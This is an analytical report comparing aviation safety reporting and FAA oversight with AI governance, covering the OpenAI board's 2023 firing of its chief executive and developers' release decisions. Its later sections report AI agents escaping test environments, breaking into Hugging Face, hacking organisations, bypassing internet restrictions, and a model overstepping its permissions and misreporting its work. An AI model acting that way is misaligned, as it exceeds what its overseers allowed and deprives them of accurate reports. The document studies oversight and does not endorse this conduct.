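If a pilot reports a violation to NASA, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was accidental and involved no crime, crash or lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and must prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days. NASA sends back the top part of the form, stamped with the date, for the pilot to use as proof, and keeps no record of the pilot's name.

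NASA received about 400 reports a month in the reporting system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 in total. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and if it describes a hazard, they can alert someone with the power to remove it. They have sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Most reports get little further attention. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, once reported that staff fully processed only 20% of them and that the system's funding had been flat since 1997.

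NASA can't fix the reported problems itself, but others often respond. In 2023 an analyst passed on a report about a navigation point near Chicago, where pilots' charts and controllers' charts showed waiting planes circling in different directions. The FAA arranged to correct the charts. In another case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X marking closed pavement. AOPA credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

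NASA chose the chart and airport examples to illustrate its successes, and nobody knows how many crashes the system has prevented. The number of reports can't be used to work this out either. Pilots have the most to gain from reporting a mistake that a controller may have seen, so the reports are not a representative sample of all mistakes, and the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating them as one. The system is good at finding hazards, but its reports can't be used to measure how common those hazards are.

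### Reports that go to the employer or the regulator

In the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees submit reports to their own company, which passes them to a committee with members from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes how the committee resolves problems through correction rather than punishment, even when an employee or the airline has broken a rule. The airline would find it harder to use a report against an employee with the union on the committee, and harder to ignore a hazard with the FAA on it.

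The FAA published its first guidance on the programme in January 1997. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, an early study covered a trial with one airline's pilots. By 2009, 172 agreements covered pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and flight attendants. The FAA's more recent guidance, *AC 120-66C* (2020), lets the event review committee accept late reports.

Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, a firm that finds its own violation, tells the FAA and fixes it pays no civil penalty. The firm proposes a "comprehensive fix", which the FAA inspector responsible for the firm has to accept. The FAA's *AC 00-58C* requires the fix to include a schedule and a later check that it worked. This is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, which only reduces the penalty. A firm that pays only for the fix has less reason to avoid violations. But the FAA doesn't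 reward mandatory reporting, because it excludes firms that the rules already require to report defects.

In *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, concluded that voluntary disclosure gave the agency important information it might not otherwise have received. But the inspector general also found that the FAA often didn't know the root causes of the violations, partly because it didn't require airlines to identify them. If an airline reports missing ten inspections because of a faulty computer system, completing those inspections won't keep it from missing more.

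### Southwest kept flying

Southwest Airlines' 2007 disclosure shows how self-reporting can go wrong. Since 2004 the FAA had required repeated inspections of older Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks. Southwest flew 46 planes on nearly 60,000 flights between June 2006 and March 2007 without complying, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008).

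Southwest discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed required inspections on some of its planes, and it told its FAA inspector the next day. Airlines must ground planes that miss such inspections, and FAA inspectors must make sure they do. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the inspector didn't order Southwest to ground the planes. They flew for eight more days, making 1,451 flights after the disclosure, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. An investigator for Congress said that a former FAA employee had signed the disclosure for Southwest.

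Another FAA inspector, Bobby Boutris, found the lapse in Southwest's records. According to PBS's *FAA Inspectors Claim Agency Was Lax on Safety Enforcement*, he testified that he had been due to start checking the airline's compliance with such orders on 15 March, the day of the disclosure. The timing may be a coincidence, but a firm gains most from disclosing a violation just before an inspector finds it.

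The FAA's internal reviews had concluded by April 2007 that the first inspector was complicit, the DOT Office of Inspector General later told Congress. The FAA proposed the $10.2 million fine 11 months later. It was the largest fine the agency had ever sought from an airline, but it came to only about $170 for each flight made without the inspections. Southwest called the inspections "routine and redundant" and said safety had never been at risk. Even if Southwest was right about these inspections, the airline and one friendly inspector should not have been the ones to decide.

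Southwest found the problem and reported it within a day. The failure came afterwards, because one FAA official could quietly let Southwest carry on, and his superiors took almost a year to act against the airline. If the disclosure had gone to several people, as reports do in the Aviation Safety Action Program, at least one of them would probably have objected.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

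The FAA must approve a new aircraft's design and then certify each finished plane as safe to fly. It delegates much of this work to the manufacturer. Boeing pays a unit of its own employees, called authorised representatives, to check its designs and planes on the FAA's behalf.

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA doesn't have enough experts. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400, compared with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA could hire more, but it would struggle to match the knowledge of people who have spent years designing a particular plane.

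The FAA approved the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's most popular plane, in March 2017. The larger engines affected the plane's stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. In March 2019 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

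Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing never gave this result to the FAA or to airlines, and that no rule required it to.

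In 2013 one of the authorised representatives agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative, possibly the same one, raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, two problems that were central to both crashes. He didn't pass his concerns on to the FAA, and his colleagues dismissed them or didn't investigate them properly. According to DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, Boeing told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals didn't need to mention MCAS because it would operate only far outside normal flight. MCAS activated in normal flight on both planes that crashed.

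So the FAA got reassurance about MCAS but not the findings that contradicted it. In the committee's report, Democratic staff blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane had complied with the regulations, which, if true, is a reason to worry about the regulations.

### The 2016 survey

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA, and more than 520 took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure.

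In their comments, representatives also mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about having two roles, so these figures don't mean that managers told 39% of them to approve something unsafe. But a representative with too little time to check a design properly may approve something unsafe without anyone telling them to.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure, but that is little comfort when almost a third feared using it. The committee got the survey from a whistleblower. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure on its representatives, but it sent the first in June 2019, after both crashes.

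Boeing employees outside the unit also had trouble getting a response. In mid-2018, Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, recommended pausing production because of exhausted workers and quality problems. His boss told him that Boeing, unlike the military, had to make a profit. Pierson wrote to Boeing's board the following February and never got a reply. After the second crash, he and his lawyers sent three letters to the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview and did so only under pressure from Congress. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign to NASA gets a faster response. The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to the crashes.

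### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including how a system that can move the controls on its own might fail. Before the FAA can delegate approval of a critical design feature, it has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It also has to approve each member of units like Boeing's that approve designs on the FAA's behalf, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with the members' work.

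The law kept delegation but corrected several of the failures in the MAX's certification. For example, the FAA would now have to check the four-second assumption. Representatives' fear for their careers is harder to legislate against, since Boeing still employs them.

The FAA had already taken back one part of the work in November 2019, when it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. These certificates confirm that a finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In August 2023 FAA officials tried to return this authority to Boeing. The inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and that the 787 decision rested on three inspections, according to View from the Wing. The plan stalled after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

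The second attempt was better. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks so the FAA could compare the results. After eight months, the FAA had found similar production quality whoever issued the certificates, so it returned full authority to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). In May 2025, it had renewed Boeing's wider delegated powers for three years.

Alternating weeks is a clever test because it compares a company's judgement with the regulator's on the same product. However, Boeing knew it was being tested and had good reason to be careful. The test also covered only whether planes matched their design, and MCAS was dangerous because of its design. The good result is therefore weak evidence of how well Boeing's employees would judge a dangerous new design.

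### What would carry over to AI

Pilots report to NASA because it neither employs nor punishes them. AI company employees have no equivalent place to report. Their warnings usually go to the company that owns the model, and at OpenAI the early reports of misbehaving agents never reached anyone who understood them. Copying NASA's system would also require a different kind of protection, because pilots mainly need protection from the FAA, while AI researchers are more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing secrets.

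Removing names from reports would protect AI researchers less than it protects pilots. NASA gets about 400 reports every working day, so a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is one of many. Few people use an unreleased model, so a detailed report about one nearly identifies its author. A shared reporting body for all the AI companies would help a little, as would a rule that it publish reports only in groups.

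The second condition, a steady supply of small events to learn from, largely holds for AI. Agents exceed their instructions often enough that developers can count the incidents, and some of these failures are early versions of worse ones, as OpenAI found with the Hugging Face break-in. Biological weapons are different, because a person who gets dangerous help from a model won't report it, and there may be no small accidents before the large one.

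People in aviation also share an interest in avoiding crashes, since pilots are on board and a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline. An airline loses nothing by warning a rival about a confusing chart. AI developers have some shared interest too, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. But their customers are often not the people at risk, and describing a failure in detail may reveal how a model works. Even in aviation, the shared interest didn't stop Boeing from putting its schedule first when it was trying to catch up with Airbus.

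Cost probably matters as much as any of these. The hazards corrected through NASA's reports were often cheap to fix, like a chart or a painted X. Southwest would have had to ground 46 planes, and Boeing might have had to delay its most important product, and both companies carried on. An AI reporting system modelled on NASA's could therefore do a lot of good with minor failures that one company has noticed and another hasn't. It would do much less when a finding means delaying a flagship model, because someone outside the company needs the power to block the release.

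## The OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive in November 2023

A company's directors can, in principle, stop its managers without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI's directors tried in November 2023, when they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to fire him lost their seats.

### A board with no duty to investors

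OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power. Microsoft invested $13 billion in the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of making AI that benefits humanity, and investors had no vote in choosing them. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it could resist pressure from investors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

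David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the same trial that a nonprofit has no owners. He said its directors don't manage it, but they choose the chief executive and can dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid witness for one side, but nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's board had this power.

He and McCauley were testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Much of the sworn evidence about the firing comes from the trial, held in the spring of 2026. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court wasn't deciding whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

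### From the vote to the reinstatement

Several directors left in quick succession before the firing. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and McCauley. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He later testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

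On 16 November the four directors voted unanimously to fire Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told him on a video call the next day and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company.

The directors gave almost no further explanation. Murati and other executives told them to explain themselves or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. McCauley testified that the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

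That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic under Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembers the other directors as more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and everyone else at OpenAI. Nearly all the staff, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion and was unlikely to survive the company's collapse.

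On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

### What the directors said Altman kept from them

Toner testified that the removal had "no one single cause" but resulted from a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The examples of this pattern vary a lot in importance.

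The most serious allegation concerns the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

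Murati testified about a similar case, in which Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Schizer's opinion was that a board can't accept a chief executive doing this even if the model turns out to be safe. That is right, because a chief executive who skips a review is relying on luck.

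Other examples have less to do with danger. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Directors were also surprised that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, was uneasy about a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both men had disclosed their interest and stayed out of the vote, so this is weak evidence that Altman misled anyone.

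Altman denied the main charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board" and blaming "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Misunderstandings could explain the confusion over which GPT-4 changes the committee had approved. They are a less plausible explanation for all the charges, since several people would have had to misunderstand Altman on unrelated subjects.

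Most of the witnesses had interests of their own. Murati runs a rival start-up, Zilis has four children with Musk, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Sutskever's testimony is harder to discount because he would lose money if it damaged OpenAI, in which he estimated his stake at about $7 billion.

### Sutskever's 52-page memo

Sutskever set out the case against Altman in a memo after the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

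OpenAI's lawyer then asked Sutskever where the contents of his document had come from. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also the source of the claim that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job running Y Combinator, a start-up investor, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. In the section on the safety board, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the view of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon either, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board's review.

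Ilya Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain people, but he didn't know whether they had. When the lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to those people himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view of the safety board episode.

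The memo was a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for firing somebody the next day. The directors may well have been right, since Murati's testimony in 2026 gave a first-hand account of one of the memo's central allegations, and she also said Altman had at times been deceptive with her. But in November 2023 they had little evidence that would have convinced a sceptical employee, and their main sources were two executives who would soon ask for Altman's return.

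The directors had a reason not to check more widely, because any executive they questioned might have warned Altman, who could then have tried to change the board first. After Toner published an article in October that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, he and Altman had already discussed whether she should leave, and Sutskever had at one point supported her removal. Still, the board could have put Altman on leave while a law firm investigated, which would have kept him away from the evidence without committing the directors to a verdict.

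### What the law firm concluded

The new board formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the firing. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved too fast, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

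These findings are less damaging to the old board than they first appear. The review ruled out several causes for the firing, but the chief executive's statements to the board, which the directors had complained about, were not among them. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public announcement had accurately described its reasons. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, so the firm could have found that removal was not required even if the chief executive had misled his directors several times.

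OpenAI didn't disclose whether WilmerHale thought Altman had misled anyone. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the summary of the review didn't explain where the mistrust came from. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, the directors on the special committee. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have called that deal into question. OpenAI commissioned the inquiry and decided how much of it to publish, as JPMorgan did with its review of the London Whale losses.

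The summary also fits poorly with some of the evidence. Sutskever told the directors that Altman was creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". McCauley testified that the board doubted it had meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise. The directors were most plausibly worried about not being told the truth when a dangerous product arrived, rather than about a particular product.

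### How little the board could see

The firing shows how hard it is to judge a company when the chief executive controls most of what the people judging it hear. It isn't a clear example of a company overruling a danger finding, because nobody had shown the board a test result that made a model look dangerous, and the directors weren't trying to stop a release. If they had been able to point to such a result, the staff might have reacted differently.

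"We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified. The directors had few other ways to check what was happening at the company. As far as Sutskever remembered, McCauley was at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and Toner didn't attend every meeting in person. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to keep 20 full-time employees inside the company, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft, an investor, could therefore have had more people inside OpenAI than the board, which was supposed to resist investors.

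A board in this position may learn of a major event too late, as OpenAI's did when it found out about ChatGPT's launch from social media, or hear of problems from executives who have their own grievances and whose claims are hard to check. The joint safety committee could have solved part of this problem by sending its decisions straight to the directors, who would then not have needed to ask Altman how many GPT-4 changes it had approved.

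### Why the firing didn't last

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, as WilmerHale agreed, but they could not make anyone stay. An employee who resigns alone usually gives up shares and familiar colleagues, but Microsoft's offer let OpenAI's staff resign as a group and keep working together. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so the staff could probably have continued much of the same work.

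Once enough people had signed the letter, even someone who agreed with the board had a reason to sign. Suppose an employee holds $1 million of OpenAI shares and thinks the board was right to remove Altman. If nearly all her colleagues leave, her shares will be worth little whether or not she signs. If her signature helps bring Altman back, her shares keep their value and she keeps her job. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that the staff wanted the company to survive, but much weaker evidence that they trusted Altman.

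Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and undermining her, but she wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever gave a similar reason for reversing his vote to remove Altman, and said he hadn't been worried about losing his own shares.

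Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied that he had demanded Altman's return. He described the job offers as a contingency plan while he waited for the board's explanation. Whatever he intended, the offers made the staff's threat to leave believable. He testified that he feared employees would leave en masse, which would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft", and that he wanted to help Altman get his job back, according to The American Bazaar.

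A director who cared only about safety could also have agreed to reinstate OpenAI's chief executive. If its staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued at a company whose chief executive testified that its responsibility was to its shareholders. The nonprofit would have kept its legal powers over a company with almost no staff. Executives told the directors that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that it would be consistent. He agreed that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but not at the time. Toner's argument would be much stronger if closing OpenAI would have ended the dangerous work, but it almost certainly would not have.

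The board was partly to blame for the failure. Nadella called its handling of the firing "amateur city". Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and admitted he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale found that the board had not anticipated that the firing would destabilise the company. A board with written reasons, checked evidence and an interim chief executive who had promised to stand by the decision might have held out. Warning Microsoft first might not have helped, since it would have given the largest investor more time to object.

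The pressure would be greater today. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 17 times the valuation at which its employees were preparing to sell shares in 2023.

### The new board and the Safety and Security Committee

In March 2024 Altman returned to the board, and three new directors joined it. They were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. The hotline could give directors information that the old board lacked, if reports about the chief executive reach them without passing through his staff.

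Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) described a board that puts more pressure on the company to deliver returns and is unlikely to fire Altman again. This is one columnist's view, but directors who saw what happened to their predecessors have reason to hesitate before trying to remove him.

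OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its first members, which made it a poor check on him, but he left that September and it became an independent committee of directors. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee reviews the safety of major models and can delay a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, only makes recommendations.

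The committee's authority grew in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, and they attached conditions to the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. When those directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee remains part of the Foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Kolter can attend the corporation's board meetings without being a member.

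The committee's power over releases matters because OpenAI interprets its own thresholds, sometimes leniently, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the committee isn't bound by that interpretation. This power is also easier to use than the old board's power to remove the chief executive, which it tried to use in 2023. A month's delay to a model is unlikely to make employees resign in large numbers, so the committee could refuse a release without threatening the company's survival.

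However, the committee still depends on OpenAI for most of its information, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. The conditions also describe the committee's strongest power as one over releases. Stopping releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

The Foundation also has a large stake in OpenAI, which OpenAI's lawyer valued at about $200 billion during the 2026 trial. A decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would therefore cost the charity about $2 billion. This is why the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' finances when they decide safety questions matters, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a director had followed it.

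The committee has no well-known record of overruling management. In a 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. It may have done so privately, but a company that announces its pauses could also announce which ones its directors ordered. That would be the best evidence that the committee works.

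### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, by contrast, investors elect some of the directors, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the others. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and that the number of directors they may choose rises over time to a majority of the board.

The trust has used this power to choose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a technology company, which OpenAI's directors in 2023 mostly didn't, but neither made his career in AI safety. There is no public sign that the trust has used its influence to delay a model. In February 2026 it didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with the change.

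The trust's independence is also limited, because Anthropic's 2023 rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust, or its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard for an untested arrangement. That is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes too, but it means that shareholders could weaken the trust if it ever cost them enough money to unite them against it.

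Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, which would take longer than the vote at OpenAI and be harder to keep secret. The delay might help by giving the directors time to gather evidence and explain themselves. But Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power, and either could offer jobs to its staff, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

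## What developers have done with alarming results

Managers, rather than directors, have made the known decisions to hold AI models back. Managers have also released models after warnings. The table lists the best-documented decisions of both kinds from 2025 to early December 2026.

| Date | Developer | Finding | Decision | Cost | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 might help with weapons | Released with stronger safeguards | Some blocked harmless requests | Filters yes, tests no |
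| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent might help a novice with biological weapons | Released with stronger safeguards | Some blocked harmless requests | Filters yes, tests no |
| August 2025 | xAI | Grok Code Fast 1 lied more often than xAI's limit allowed | Released | None | Yes, xAI published the limit and the score |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex rated High in cybersecurity | Released without safeguards that critics said the rules required | Public criticism | Partly |
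| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos strong at hacking, safeguards unfinished | Access for a few partners only | Part of a lead of several months, according to Anthropic | Dates partly, lead no |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Two-week pause in some training, longer for the largest run | Undisclosed delays to research | Break-in yes, pause no |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Delayed release, limited access to hacking skills | About four weeks | Partly, an outside firm tested it |
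| August 2026 | Anthropic | Models hacked three organisations | Paused some training environments | Delayed product features | Mostly no |
| By September 2026 | Meta | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Delayed a Muse model | Unknown | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Agent got around internet restrictions | Paused training of its most capable models | Unknown | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its permissions and misreported its work | Shelved | One flagship release | No |
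| By October 2026 | Anthropic | No specific finding | Delayed the next model's training by at least six weeks | Part of its lead | No |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | METR estimated that AI progress at the company had nearly doubled in speed | Released Mythos 5.2 | None | Partly, METR saw internal data |

### Which decisions were costly

A delay is good evidence of a developer's caution if the developer would have gained by going ahead. It is weaker evidence if customers would have disliked the model's fault anyway, if a public incident had already made going ahead look reckless, or if the developer had another good model to sell.

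The decisions about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse websites and carry out tasks for users, required little sacrifice because both companies still released their products. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. No incident had forced either company to act, and both could have called their results inconclusive and done nothing.

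Anthropic gave up more by delaying the public release of a model as strong as Claude Mythos. It had such a model in February 2026, but its safeguards against hackers weren't ready, so it gave access to only a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences. It released a Mythos-level model to the public in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei later cited this four-month delay in defence of the company. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes his estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

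This is probably the best example of costly restraint. Mythos was dangerous because it was good at something customers would pay for, and no public break-in had forced Anthropic to act. But the estimate of the cost comes from Amodei, some of the four months would have been needed for ordinary testing anyway, and Anthropic still had older models to sell. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restriction.

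Anthropic decided that Fable 5, the public version, was safe enough to release in June, but the Trump administration then had it taken offline because there was a way to bypass its safeguards. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz thought the fix the government demanded was impossible, because a model that can write secure code can also find flaws in code.

OpenAI's August pause was much less voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well) for two weeks on models intended for release. It held back its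 largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

Limiting Astra's release was a better sign of caution. Astra had no part in the break-in, and it seemed better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the break-in and run without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra was dangerous mainly because of its skill, which customers wanted. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and it warned other customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. But OpenAI was under scrutiny for the break-in, so another careless release would have hurt the company more than usual.

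Anthropic was slower to admit that it needed to pause anything. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments after hacks by its own models. It had announced those hacks on 30 July, so some of the pauses had probably begun before its claim about guardrails.

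Anthropic's response was still substantial. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic gave up new features it could have sold, but only after the hacks had become public.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The delay is impossible to judge, though it may have been a response to a test that summer in which a Muse model hacked another company.

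OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The breach was minor, so this pause looks more cautious than the one in August. But OpenAI had restarted its largest run less than a month earlier, after deciding that its new security was good enough. Its models had also been visiting American government websites, so the company had reason to expect more bad publicity if it kept training.

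### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the flagship model it had released earlier that month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, explained the decision, which followed concerns that the company's own researchers had raised during testing.

The model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

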